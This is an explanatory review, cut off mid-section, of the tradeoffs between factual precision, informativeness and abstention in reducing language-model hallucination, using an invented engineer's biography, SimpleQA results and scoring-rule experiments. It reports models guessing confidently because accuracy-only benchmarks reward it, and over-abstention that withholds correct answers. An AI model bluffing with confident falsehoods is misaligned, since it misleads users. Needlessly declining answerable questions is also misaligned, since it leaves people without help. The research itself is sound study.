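# Tradeoffs between factual precision, informativeness and helpfulness in reducing language-model hallucination

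## What an answer can lose when a model stops making things up

A large language model is a program that generates text one word at a time, drawing each word from probabilities it learned from an enormous body of writing. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on these models. They answer factual questions fluently and often correctly, but they also state falsehoods, which researchers call hallucinations. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) defines these as plausible but false statements generated by a language model.

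When a model hallucinates about the world, it presents a false statement as fact. *Siren's Song in the AI Ocean*, a survey by Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), also uses the word "hallucination" for answers that contradict the user's input or contradict themselves. The tradeoff between accuracy and content arises chiefly with the first kind.

Developers can make such statements rarer in many ways, most of which have side effects. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) lists the usual ones: answers carry less information, models decline questions regardless of how hard they are, or general skills such as following instructions get worse.

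### Why an unsure model still gives a specific answer

During pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next word in text that nobody has labeled true or false. Spelling follows patterns, so spelling mistakes mostly disappear as models grow, but a little-known person's birthday can't be inferred from anything else in the text. The model does learn that a date comes after "was born on". When it completes that sentence for an obscure person, its probability spreads over many dates and sampling picks one. The resulting sentence has the same grammar and tone as a sentence about Einstein.

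Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, prove a lower bound for an idealised version of this case. After pretraining, the error rate on arbitrary facts is at least roughly the share of training facts that appear exactly once. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the model should hallucinate on at least about a fifth of birthdays. Country capitals appear often, and models rarely get them wrong. The bound assumes that the model's probabilities match real frequencies, which pretraining encourages, and it does not cover what later training can fix.

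Later training could teach a model to say "I don't know", and to some extent it does. But most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. A guessed birthday has a 1-in-365 chance of earning the point, so guessing scores better on average unless errors lose points. Developers who choose models by these scores therefore end up choosing models that guess. The guesses also tend to be precise. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) compare them to a student bluffing in an exam by writing "September 30" when "Sometime in autumn" would have been honest. In November 2025, the same group asked three chatbots what PGGB stands for and got three wrong answers: "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", the name of an investment fund, and "Perfect Guard Group Buy".

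### One biography, thirty claims

Suppose someone asks a chatbot for a biography of Edda Korvin, an invented bridge engineer. To score the answer, an evaluator first splits it into claims, short statements that can each be checked separately. "The Hungarian engineer Edda Korvin, born in Pécs on 14 March 1921" contains four claims, about her nationality, profession, birthplace and birth date. *FACTSCORE* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) introduced a widely used score based on this idea. Biographies from the three commercial systems it studied averaged between 26 and 41 claims, and human-written ones averaged 29, so thirty claims is an ordinary length.

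Korvin's first draft has 30 claims, of which 24 are true. Two fractions describe it:

- factual precision = true claims in the answer ÷ all claims in the answer = 24/30 = 80%
- factual recall = listed facts that the answer contains ÷ all facts on the list

Measuring recall requires a list of the facts a good answer should contain. In *Beyond Precision*, Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026) extract this list from documents retrieved for the question and rank the facts by importance. Suppose Korvin's list has 40 facts and each of the 24 true claims in the draft matches a different one. Recall is then 24/40, or 60%. The same draft could have scored 100% against a list of only 24 facts, so a recall figure means little without knowing who made the list and how.

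Now suppose the system rates its confidence in every claim, and ten ratings fall below some cut-off. Five of those ten claims are false and five are true. The sixth false claim gets a high rating, so the cut-off misses it. The numbers are made up, but low confidence typically flags many of the errors along with some true claims. A cautious system can handle the ten doubtful claims in four ways.

| Version | Claims | True | False | Precision | Recall | What the reader no longer learns |
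|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First draft | 30 | 24 | 6 | 80% | 60% | |
| Doubtful claims dropped | 20 | 19 | 1 | 95% | 47.5% | Five true facts |
| Doubtful claims made vaguer | 30 | 28 | 2 | 93% | 47.5% to 70% | The exact details of five true facts |
| Doubtful claims hedged | 30 | 24 | 6 | 80% or 95% | 60% | That five true facts are certain |
| Request declined | 0 | 0 | 0 | Undefined | 0% | All 24 true facts |

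The simplest repair is to delete the doubtful claims. This removes Korvin's birth date, which was one of the five claims that were doubtful but true. The deletion leaves no visible gap, so a reader who never saw the draft has no reason to think anything is missing.

The vaguer version changes "born on 14 March 1921" to "born in the early 1920s". True claims stay true when they are made vaguer. Four of the five false claims also become true, because only a detail was wrong. For example, the draft said Korvin graduated in 1947, but she graduated in 1946, so "in the 1940s" is correct. The fifth claimed a prize she never won, and "she won an award for her work" is also false. That leaves two errors, counting the one with the high rating. Recall now depends on how strict the judge is. A strict judge, who doesn't accept a decade as a birth date, credits only the 19 true claims that were left unchanged.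 A lenient judge could credit all 28 true claims, which would give the vaguer version higher recall than the draft.

Hedging keeps every claim and adds "possibly" or "I am not certain" to the ten uncertain ones. If the scorer ignores such wording, precision stays at 80%. If the scorer counts only plain assertions, precision rises to 95%, because 19 of 20 are true. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, define hallucinations as confident errors, meaning errors stated without suitable qualification. By their definition, the hedged biography has one hallucination and the draft had six. The reader keeps all the content, but only half of the hedged claims are true and the wording doesn't distinguish them from the false ones, so anyone who needs a hedged detail, such as the birth date, has to look it up.

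Abstention means declining to answer because of uncertainty, as distinct from refusing a harmful request. An empty answer contains no false claims, but its precision is 0/0, which is undefined. Min and colleagues' score therefore averages only over the requests that a model answers, so a model could raise its average by declining every difficult biography. Researchers use the terms over-abstention and over-refusal for cases where a model abstains on questions it would have answered correctly.

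Zhang and colleagues name several of these losses and classify them as faults separate from hallucination. They call it ambiguity when an answer describes Paris as "The capital of a European country" though the user asked for the capital of France, incompleteness when it explains two of the four steps for changing a tyre, and under-informativeness when a model that should be able to answer says "Sorry, I don't know". All of these answers pass a test that counts only false statements.

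### Why precision alone misleads

The answer "Edda Korvin was an engineer" contains one claim, which is true, so its precision is 100%. That is higher than any version in the table, including the one with nineteen true claims. Min and colleagues recognized this weakness in their metric and recommended reporting the score alongside the abstention rate and the average number of claims. They also describe a short biography of Mary I of England that is accurate throughout and explains how she lost her place in the line of succession, but not how she regained it and became queen.

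Min and colleagues' results show that models with the same precision can produce very different amounts of true and false information. Two small models from 2023, Alpaca 7B and Vicuna 7B, both scored around 40%, but Alpaca's biographies averaged about 17 claims and Vicuna's about 46. That works out to roughly 7 true and 10 false claims per biography for Alpaca, and 18 true and 27 false for Vicuna. Which biography is better depends on how much an error would harm the reader, which precision doesn't measure. They also found that claims late in an answer are less accurate than early ones, so stopping sooner should raise precision even if the model has learned nothing.

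Evaluators can use other measures alongside precision, but each has a drawback. *Informativeness* is how much true and relevant content an answer gives, and studies count it differently. *Factuality on Demand* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes it in the introduction as the number of supported statements relative to the length of the output, but its formal definition counts all claims, correct or not. In Korvin's draft, 24 of the 30 claims are supported, and adding another fabricated prize would make the draft more informative under the formal definition.

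*Coverage* is the share of questions that a model answers, or the share of content that survives filtering. A system that writes nine of twelve requested biographies has 75% coverage. For a single answer, *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) divides the information in the revised text by the information in the original. More specific claims carry more information, so a full date outweighs a decade. This measure captures the loss in the vaguer version, which a plain count of claims misses. But the original's false claims also count as information, so deleting exactly Korvin's six errors would lower coverage (to 80%, if every claim weighed the same) even though the reader would lose nothing true.

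*Helpfulness* is how well an answer serves the person who asked. Researchers usually measure it by showing human or machine judges two systems' answers to the same request and recording how often the judges prefer each system's answer, which is called its win rate. Win rates reflect relevance and clarity, which counts of claims leave out. But a judge who cannot check the facts of Korvin's career may well prefer the full draft, with its six errors, to the shorter and more accurate version.

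### Moving along the frontier and moving the frontier

The system could have deleted more or fewer than ten claims by ranking all thirty by confidence and keeping only those above a cutoff. Keeping all thirty gives 24 true claims and 6 false ones. Keeping the top twenty gives 19 true and 1 false, so this cutoff removes five true claims along with five errors. If the remaining error ranks thirteenth, the system has to cut the answer to the top twelve claims to exclude it, which removes seven more true claims.

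These results lie on a curve, and changing the cut-off moves the system along it. The curve is a Pareto frontier if no available method can remove more errors without losing true content, or keep more true content without admitting more errors. Changing the cut-off may produce an answer that suits a medical user better than the draft did, but it doesn't make the model better at distinguishing its true claims from its false ones. Yona and colleagues complain that many reported reductions in hallucination come from "simply sliding along the existing tradeoff curve".

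A better system might delete the five doubtful errors and keep the five doubtful truths. The biography would then have 25 claims, 24 of them true, for a precision of 96% and a recall still at 60%. This moves the frontier because the biography has fewer errors and the same true content. The version that dropped all ten claims has nearly the same precision, 95%, but gives the reader five fewer facts. Yona and colleagues propose testing a new method by holding the error rate fixed and checking whether the method gives the reader more.

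The frontier can move because the model has learned more facts or because its confidence better distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. Yona and colleagues argue that most of the progress on simple factual questions has come from added knowledge. Training can apparently move the frontier too, since Chen and colleagues report that a model made substantially fewer false claims afterwards, while the number of correct ones hardly changed.

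Neither axis of such a plot measures specificity. The vaguer biography, with 28 true claims and 2 false ones, therefore looks better than the draft in every respect, even though its claims are less specific. Hedging can also seem to have no downside, because the plot doesn't show that it leaves readers less sure of the answer.

Researchers disagree about how much of this loss is unavoidable. Yona and colleagues argue that eliminating all errors must mean losing some useful answers, because models may be unable to distinguish all their errors from what they know. Kalai and colleagues cite proofs that lend this view some support, showing that, for broad classes of languages, a model that generalises beyond its training data must either produce some invalid output or fail to produce the full range of valid output. Yet they themselves attribute hallucination to training objectives and scoring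 incentives, and OpenAI denies that it is inevitable, arguing that a model can abstain.

The two positions are closer than they sound. A model can avoid every error by abstaining, but in Korvin's case that omits 24 true facts. In practice, the positions differ over how many true claims must be lost for a given reduction in errors, even with the best confidence signal available. They also differ over how many are lost because of the training method or because the score did not count omissions. Korvin's birth date was dropped because the system could not distinguish it from an error, but whether the answer could still have given the decade depends on the method.

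## When answering beats abstaining: two models and one experiment on SimpleQA

When a question has one short answer, such as Edda Korvin's birth date, the model can't leave out doubtful claims and keep the rest. Setting aside vaguer and hedged replies for now, the tradeoff comes down to whether the model gives a date or abstains.

SimpleQA, a test that OpenAI published in 2024, has 4,326 questions of this kind. One asks in which years the Mexican general Antonio López de Santa Anna was vice president. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA*, each question needed a single indisputable answer that would not change over time, and most had to make GPT-4o or GPT-3.5, two earlier OpenAI models, hallucinate. SimpleQA is therefore probably much harder than everyday use, so its error rates are useful for comparing models but don't predict how often a chatbot misleads its users.

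A grader marks each SimpleQA reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes the ideal model as one that gets as many questions right as possible and doesn't attempt those it isn't confident about. In September 2025, Kalai and colleagues used SimpleQA to compare two small OpenAI models, o4-mini and the newer gpt-5-thinking-mini.

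| | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 24% | 22% |
| Wrong | 75% | 26% |
| Abstained | 1% | 52% |
| Attempted accuracy (right ÷ answered) | 24% | 46% |

A leaderboard that ranks models by accuracy puts o4-mini two points ahead of the newer model. But per hundred questions, o4-mini abstained 51 fewer times, which produced a net 2 more right answers and 49 more wrong ones.

### The penalty at which a guess stops paying

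Which model is better depends on how bad a wrong answer is. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses L points, where L is the error penalty. If an answer has probability p of being right, giving it earns p − (1 − p)L on average. Abstaining earns nothing, so answering is the better choice when

- p − (1 − p)L > 0, which rearranges to
- p > L/(1 + L).

The right-hand side is the confidence threshold, t. It is 0 when errors carry no penalty, 50% when L is 1, 75% when L is 3 and 90% when L is 9. Solving for L gives L = t/(1 − t), so someone who wants answers only when they are at least 90% likely to be right should set L to 9.

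*Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces this reasoning to C. K. Chow, who in 1970 worked out when a recognition system should reject an input instead of classifying it. Chow's rule is to reject when the chance of a mistake exceeds the penalty for rejecting divided by the penalty for a mistake. The threshold above is the same rule, with penalties measured as points lost compared with a right answer. An abstention loses 1 point and an error loses 1 + L, so a model should answer when its chance of error is below 1/(1 + L).

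Over a whole test, a model's average score is its share of right answers minus L times its share of wrong ones:

- o4-mini: 0.24 − 0.75L
- gpt-5-thinking-mini: 0.22 − 0.26L

The two scores are equal when 0.02 = 0.49L, so o4-mini scores higher only if L is below 2/49, or about 0.04. That penalty corresponds to a threshold of about 4%. A user would prefer o4-mini only if they would rather get an answer with a 95% chance of being false than "I don't know".

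At L = 1, gpt-5-thinking-mini scores −0.04 and o4-mini scores −0.51, but a program that replied "I don't know" to every question would score 0 and beat both. A model outscores that program only if its attempted accuracy is above t, which is 50% at L = 1, and neither model reaches 50% on SimpleQA. o4-mini scores below 0 once L passes 0.32, and gpt-5-thinking-mini does once L passes about 0.85.

The 46% is an average, though. gpt-5-thinking-mini was presumably very likely to be right on some of the questions it answered and very unlikely on others. It would have scored above zero if it had answered only the first kind, but it could have done that only if its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones well enough.

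### When abstaining has a cost too

So far an abstention has cost nothing, but a person who asks a question usually wants an answer. If an abstention loses c points, answering is better when p − (1 − p)L > −c, and the threshold becomes

- t = (L − c)/(1 + L).

If c is as large as L, the threshold is zero and the model should always answer. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) describes a training set-up with an adjustable c. A right answer earns 1, a wrong one loses 1, and the experimenters choose the reward for "I don't know". A reward of −0.5 makes c equal to 0.5 and lowers the threshold to 25%. A reward of +0.5 makes c equal to −0.5 and raises the threshold to 75%.

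At L = 1, even a small c can put gpt-5-thinking-mini narrowly ahead of the silent program. When c = 0.1, the threshold is 45%, and the model scores −0.092 against the program's −0.1. A larger c favors o4-mini, which hardly ever abstains. At c = 0.5, o4-mini is the better of the two models for any L below 0.56. So preferring o4-mini can be rational for someone who finds "I don't know" nearly as bad as a wrong answer.

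The values of L and c depend on how the answer will be used. The values in this table are invented, and reasonable people would choose others.

| Situation | L | c | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pub quiz with no deduction for wrong answers | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Trivia question asked out of curiosity | 0.5 | 0.1 | 27% |
| Case citation for a court filing | 9 | 0.2 | 88% |
| Drug dose, with a pharmacist nearby | 19 | 0.2 | 94% |
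| Drug dose, with nobody to ask and delay dangerous | 19 | 10 | 45% |

In law, L is large and c is small, because citing a case that doesn't exist can damage a client's position and the lawyer's reputation, while a lawyer whose chatbot abstains only has to search a database. Medicine is often similar. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, note that low-confidence answers to high-stakes medical questions usually do more harm than refusals. But the last two rows concern the same dose of the same drug, and the threshold is half as high in one of them because that person has no other source of help. A developer therefore can't suit everybody by setting one threshold for medicine and another for trivia.

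On SimpleQA, gpt-5-thinking-mini was right on 46% of the questions it attempted, which is above the threshold for casual trivia. o4-mini was right on 24%, just below the threshold. The test doesn't show how either model would do on questions about drug doses or legal precedents.

### Why accuracy alone rewards guessing

Accuracy, the share of all questions answered correctly, is the case where L and c are both zero. The threshold is then also zero, so even a guessed birthday has a higher expected score than an abstention. Kalai and colleagues prove more generally in their 2026 article that abstaining is never the best reply under right-or-wrong grading, whatever probabilities a model assigns to the possible answers. This is because an abstention always scores zero, while at least one possible answer must have some chance of scoring 1.

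They also checked ten influential benchmarks for such grading. Only WildBench, which uses language models to grade replies to real user requests, gave any credit for expressing uncertainty, and it gave little. Its ten-point scale assigns 3 or 4 to a reply that doesn't help the user solve the problem and 5 or 6 to a fair reply with problems such as hallucinations. An "I don't know" could therefore score below an invented answer. SWE-bench, a test of fixing software bugs, gives zero both to a faulty fix and to an admission that the model couldn't find one.

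A technique that reduces hallucination but lowers accuracy makes a model look worse on the main leaderboards, so developers have a reason to drop it. Kalai and colleagues argue that adding a separate hallucination test wouldn't do much while hundreds of other tests still reward guessing. Better models wouldn't solve the problem either, because some questions have no answer that a model could find, and there is still no penalty for guessing on those.

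Some benchmarks also report calibration error, the gap between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. Kalai and colleagues don't accept this as a substitute for a penalty for wrong answers. A model that answered every question wrongly, with a stated confidence of 0% each time, would have a perfect calibration score.

The proof shows the direction of the incentive, but not how much hallucination it causes. OpenAI released gpt-5-thinking-mini even though it scores lower than its predecessor on SimpleQA accuracy, so developers evidently consider more than accuracy.

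Still, a second comparison of the two models supports the view that o4-mini gained accuracy by guessing. Kalai and colleagues ran both models again for the 2026 article, where the newer one appears as GPT-5-mini. They asked the questions once without instructions and once telling the models never to abstain.

| | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, no instruction | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
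| GPT-5-mini, no instruction | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, told never to abstain | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini, told never to abstain | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

Without instructions, o4-mini led GPT-5-mini by 4.6 points on SimpleQA, but GPT-5-mini led by 1.6 points when both models had to answer. The older model, o4-mini, had been ahead because it guessed more often, despite having slightly less factual knowledge.

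In the two GPT-5-mini rows, the model gave 5.8 fewer right answers and 55.9 fewer wrong ones per hundred questions when it was free to abstain. Roughly one in eleven of the answers it held back would have been right, so abstaining gives a better score if the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about 0.1 times the credit for a right one. Its accuracy on the questions it attempted rose from 22% to 43%. Abstaining at random would have left that figure at 22%, so the model had some ability to tell which of its answers were doubtful.

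### An experiment with the scoring rule in the prompt

Students taking school exams with error penalties know the rule before they start, but benchmarks with such penalties have usually not told the model about them. Kalai and colleagues propose adding the scoring rule to the prompt, and call this an open rubric. With a closed rubric, which is the usual case, the prompt contains only the question.

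Their prompt gives credit for abstaining instead of penalizing errors. At t = 75%, they tell the model to abstain if its probability of being correct is below 75%, and say that an abstention counts as 75% correct. A right answer then earns 1, an abstention 0.75 and a wrong answer 0. Subtracting 0.75 from each score and dividing by 0.25 gives 1, 0 and −3, so this is equivalent to the L = 3 rule. They chose this wording because it makes it easier for people to see when a guess is worthwhile.

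To find out which kind of rubric would encourage developers to reduce hallucination, they took a simple mitigation and scored it under both. It works in three steps:

1. The model answers the question twice, independently.
2. The same model reads the question and both answers and judges whether they agree.
3. If they agree, the first answer stands. If they conflict, the reply is "I don't know".

The method works because a model will rarely guess the same birthday twice, but will usually repeat one that it has learned.

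In February 2026, the authors ran all 4,326 SimpleQA questions through four frontier models: Google's Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5, xAI's Grok 4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. (A copy of the code's documentation, *Reproducing the experiments for the paper*, lists GPT-5.2 where the article lists GPT-5, so the exact version is uncertain.) Each cell below gives the average score without the mitigation, then with it.

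| Model | Rule unstated, L = 0 | Rule unstated, L = 1 | Rule stated, L = 0 | Rule stated, L = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

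The mitigation lowered ordinary accuracy for all four models (first column), but it raised all four scores when the same replies were graded with a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer (second column). Because the score at L = 1 is right answers minus wrong ones, subtracting it from accuracy gives the error rate. GPT-5's error rate fell from about 44% to 14% while its accuracy fell 7 points, so it lost one right answer for every four errors it avoided. Gemini 3 Pro's error rate fell from about 28% to 9%, but its accuracy fell 10 points, so it lost one right answer for every two errors avoided. The ratios for Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 were between these two. The mitigation is worthwhile for every model in the table at any penalty above roughly 0.5.

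When the prompt stated the rule, the mitigation raised the score at every penalty tested, including zero, so a developer who used such tests would have no reason to reject it.

The method was different at zero, where the instruction was never to abstain. The authors changed the third step so that when the two answers conflicted, the model chose the better one instead of replying "I don't know". The small gains in the third column come from that choice, not from abstaining, which still loses right answers. Stating the rule lets a system abstain when that helps and use its second answer for something else when it doesn't.

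The second column also shows that the mitigation would score higher under a penalty of 1 even if the model weren't told about the penalty. Kalai and colleagues report the same for the higher penalties. Stating the scoring rule has separate benefits. At L = 1, it raised GPT-5 from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4 from 0.02 to 0.22 without a second answer. At L = 0, it raised Claude Opus 4.5 from 0.37 to 0.46. Without instructions, Claude had abstained on about a third of the questions, and it evidently could have answered some of them correctly.

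The experiment also used penalties of L = 3 and L = 9, which correspond to thresholds of 75% and 90%. Without the mitigation, all four models scored below zero at both, even though the prompt stated the rule. In almost every case the models abstained more as the threshold rose, but not nearly enough. The replies given without a stated rule suggest how large the losses can be. At L = 3 they score about −0.1 for Gemini 3 Pro and between −0.5 and −0.9 for the others, and at L = 9 the scores for all four range from about −1.8 to −3.7. Even Gemini 3 Pro was right on only about 72% of the questions it attempted, which is below the 75% threshold.

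### Objections to the proposal

One of several objections Kalai and colleagues raise themselves is that people rarely tell a chatbot how sure it should be. A student asking about Santa Anna doesn't add that abstention counts as 75% correct. A model could do very well under stated rules and still guess freely in ordinary conversation, where it has to infer the stakes. Closed rubrics are closer to real use in this respect.

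Real harms also vary more than a single L allows. In the paper's example, an invented expansion of an acronym does less damage than a false figure for an elevator's capacity. Overestimating that capacity is dangerous, while underestimating it is merely inconvenient. OpenAI's own guidelines for its models rank a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, but they give no numbers. Stating the rule gives the model a penalty, so it doesn't test whether the model can judge for itself that elevators call for more caution than acronyms. The paper suggests that closed-rubric tests with penalties chosen for each context could measure that, although assessing the harms would be hard.

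Sorting replies into right, wrong and abstained is also crude. None of these categories fits "I would guess 1837, but check" well, or a request to clarify the question. Even what counts as an abstention is unclear. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, compared a language-model grader with a simple rule that looked for phrases such as "I don't know" in the first sentence. For one reasoning model, the grader counted 20% of replies as abstentions and the phrase rule counted 1%. How accurately a penalty is applied therefore depends on the grader that classifies the replies.

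There is also a commercial worry, that users dislike being told "I don't know" and may prefer a product that guesses.

### Whether models follow a stated threshold

The proposal assumes that a model will follow the rule in its prompt. In a discouraging early example, Kalai and colleagues asked an open-source model for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

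Larger tests have mostly had similar results. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, told 11 frontier models the penalty for a wrong answer, allowed them to abstain and asked them to maximize their expected score. The questions covered school mathematics, medicine and graduate-level science. As the penalty rose from 1 to 100, the abstention rate stayed close to zero and the share of wrong answers barely changed. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, found similar behavior in ten models with penalties from 0.1 to 100. At a penalty of 100, a model should answer only if it is more than 99% sure, but the models still answered almost every question. Explicitly telling them to use their confidence when deciding made almost no difference.

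Wang and colleagues then asked each model how confident it was and discarded any answer whose stated confidence fell below the threshold, rather than letting the models decide when to abstain. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions, this raised every model's score at high penalties. On a scale where always abstaining scores zero, GPT-5-nano rose from −0.69 to almost zero and Gemini 3 Flash from −0.52 to −0.17.

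Wang and colleagues conclude that models often estimate their own uncertainty accurately but fail to act on it. Their results are stronger evidence for the failure to act than for the accuracy of the estimates. None of the ten models scored above zero on that test, even with the threshold applied for them, so always abstaining would still have been better. Gemini 3 Flash reported an average confidence of 89%, and its stated confidence differed from its actual accuracy by about 50 percentage points on average, which is too inaccurate for a threshold to help much.

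Kumaran and colleagues got a more favourable result with a different method. They turned SimpleQA questions into multiple-choice questions with four options and tested GPT-4o and three open models. They recorded each model's confidence when it had to choose an answer, then repeated the questions with an option to abstain. Confidence predicted abstention far better than the other factors they tested, such as the question's wording or topic. In Gemma 3, one of the open models, they also altered the internal activity associated with confidence, and the model abstained less when they raised it and more when they lowered it.

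In the final part of the study, models were prompted to choose an answer, rate their confidence, and give the answer only if the rating was above a stated threshold. Models abstained more as the threshold rose, but they didn't apply it accurately. Moon points out that GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions when the threshold was only 10%. A blind guess among four options is right 25% of the time, so no model with sensible estimates should have abstained at all. The study shows that confidence influences whether a model abstains, but not that a model can follow a given threshold.

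Moon tested the wording from the *Nature* experiment most directly, on open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. The main set was 12 versions of four models, from different stages of their training. At a threshold of 75%, they abstained on an average of 20% of questions. Moon then added one line telling the model to reply only with its answer or with "I abstain", and abstention rose to 91%.

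That jump came from the offer of a particular reply, and the models ignored the threshold. With the line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points. Without the line, the same increase lowered abstention by 5.5 points, when it should have raised it. An evaluator who saw only the jump could therefore wrongly conclude that the models had become suitably cautious. In one model, up to 40% of the questions received inconsistent decisions, such as an abstention at a low threshold and an answer at a higher one.

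A model could fail in this way because it has no usable estimate of how likely its answer is to be correct. To test this, Moon showed the models their own answer, told them the probability that it was correct, stated the rule and asked whether to give the answer or abstain. The models then only had to compare two numbers. On a measure where perfect rule-following scores 1 and ignoring the threshold scores 0, the 12 versions averaged 0.037. Two larger models outside the main set scored 0.46 and 0.31, but they still barely changed how often they abstained on real questions when the threshold rose.

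These small models may not be a guide to frontier systems. The four tested in the *Nature* experiment generally abstained more at higher thresholds, whereas the released versions of Moon's four main models, tested on a similar set of questions, showed no detectable increase in abstention between 75% and 90%. The type of question may matter too. Mohamadi, Wang and Li, like Wang and colleagues, relied mainly on reasoning problems and stated a penalty without working out the threshold it implied. Kalai and colleagues used recall questions and gave the threshold as a percentage.

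Applying the threshold outside the model, as Wang and colleagues did, at least guarantees that a stricter threshold never produces more answers. Moon asked each model whether its own answer was true, converted the response into a probability using questions with known answers, and released only answers above the threshold. The models answered 46% of questions at a threshold of 50%, 17% at 75% and 4% at 90%. At 50%, this method scored clearly better than the "I abstain" line, under which the models answered only 7%. At the higher thresholds, the advantage was small or uncertain. The advantage also depended on using suitable questions to fit the conversion. When Moon fitted the conversion on one trivia set and used it on another with more obscure facts, the system answered too often at the 75% threshold and scored worse than abstaining on every question.

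Training is another possibility, but Moon's attempt shows that the resulting skill can be narrow. Moon trained OLMo 3 7B on examples with thresholds of 50% and 90%. The model answered 31% of questions at 50%, but only 17% at the more permissive 30%, which it had not seen in training. At 75% it answered 1%, and adding the sentence "Keep your reply to a few words" before the question raised that to over 93%. Training on four thresholds instead of two made the model answer steadily less as the threshold rose, but the added sentence still made it abstain less. The same training worked better on Qwen2.5-7B, which scored above zero at the untrained 75% threshold.

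Developers can also leave the threshold out of the prompt and build a fixed penalty for wrong answers into the training reward. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) describes a small model trained this way on school mathematics problems, under different penalties. The model began with an accuracy of about 70% on the problems it answered. At penalties below a predicted tipping point, it kept answering nearly everything. Slightly above that point, where answering earns more than abstaining only if accuracy exceeds 75%, it still answered 94% of the problems, because its accuracy on the training problems passed 75% within the first 40 steps. At four times the tipping point, where the required accuracy is 90%, it reached only about 80% before it stopped answering. By the end of training, it abstained on at least 99% of the test problems, including every one it had solved in eight out of eight attempts before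 training.

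## How many right answers must be withheld: the discrimination problem

A model that abstains to avoid errors also withholds some right answers. Yona and colleagues call this loss the utility tax. They conjecture that it is unavoidable when a model that can't look anything up is asked short questions with one clear answer, mostly about obscure people and things.

### Calibration and discrimination

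Suppose a model answers 100 questions, gets 60 right and reports a confidence of 0.6 every time. Its confidence is perfectly calibrated, because answers given at 0.6 are right 60% of the time, but it doesn't help decide which answers to withhold. A threshold of 0.5 lets through all 100 answers, including the 40 errors, and a threshold of 0.7 blocks all 100, including the 60 right ones. Yona and colleagues use such a model to show that calibration doesn't guarantee discrimination, the ability of a confidence score to separate right answers from wrong ones.

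A badly calibrated model can also separate right answers from wrong ones perfectly. If a model reported 0.52 for every right answer and 0.51 for every wrong one, its calibration would be poor, but a cut-off between the two numbers would remove every error and keep every right answer.

The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer from the model has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. The model that always reports 0.6 scores 0.5, the same as a coin toss, and the one that reports 0.52 or 0.51 scores 1. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (2026) explains that the curve plots the share of right answers above a confidence cut-off against the share of wrong answers above it, for every possible cut-off.

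### Thirty-nine right answers for twenty errors

To measure the loss caused by imperfect discrimination, Yona and colleagues simulated 25,000 answers, a quarter of them wrong. They drew a confidence score for each answer from one of two overlapping distributions, with scores generally higher for right answers than for wrong ones, to imitate real models. They then adjusted the scores until the calibration was almost perfect, so that any loss had to come from the overlap. The AUROC was 0.71. They raised the confidence threshold step by step and counted the right and wrong answers that stayed above it.

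Out of 100 questions, the model starts with 75 right answers and 25 wrong ones. Cutting the error rate from 25% to 5% of all questions, including those the model declines, means withholding 39 of the 75 right answers, or 52%. A model with a higher AUROC can reach the same error rate while withholding fewer right answers.

| AUROC | Right answers withheld | Right answers given | Wrong answers given | Abstentions |
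|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.71 | 39 (52%) | 36 | 5 | 59 |
| 0.85 | 21 (about 28%) | 54 | 5 | 41 |
| 0.95 | Under 4 (under 5%) | Over 71 | 5 | Under 24 |

The 5% target is a share of all questions, not of the answers given. In the first row, the model answers 41 of every hundred questions and gets 5 wrong, so 12% of its answers are wrong. If only 5% of the answers given could be wrong, the paper's distributions would leave about 2 right answers per hundred questions.

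Removing each further error also requires withholding more right answers as the errors get fewer. With the same distributions, going from 25 errors to 20 means withholding about 3 more right answers, while going from 10 to 5 means withholding about 17 more. Under a scoring rule that penalizes errors, that last step improves the score only if the penalty for a wrong answer is at least roughly 3.5 times the credit for a right one. Much of the 52% therefore comes from the demand for very few errors, and someone who minds errors less should withhold fewer answers.

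The paper specifies its distributions only for the first row. Two bell curves of equal width, set to the same three AUROCs, give losses of about 52%, 27% and 7%, so the pattern doesn't depend much on the shapes the authors chose.

### Where real models fall

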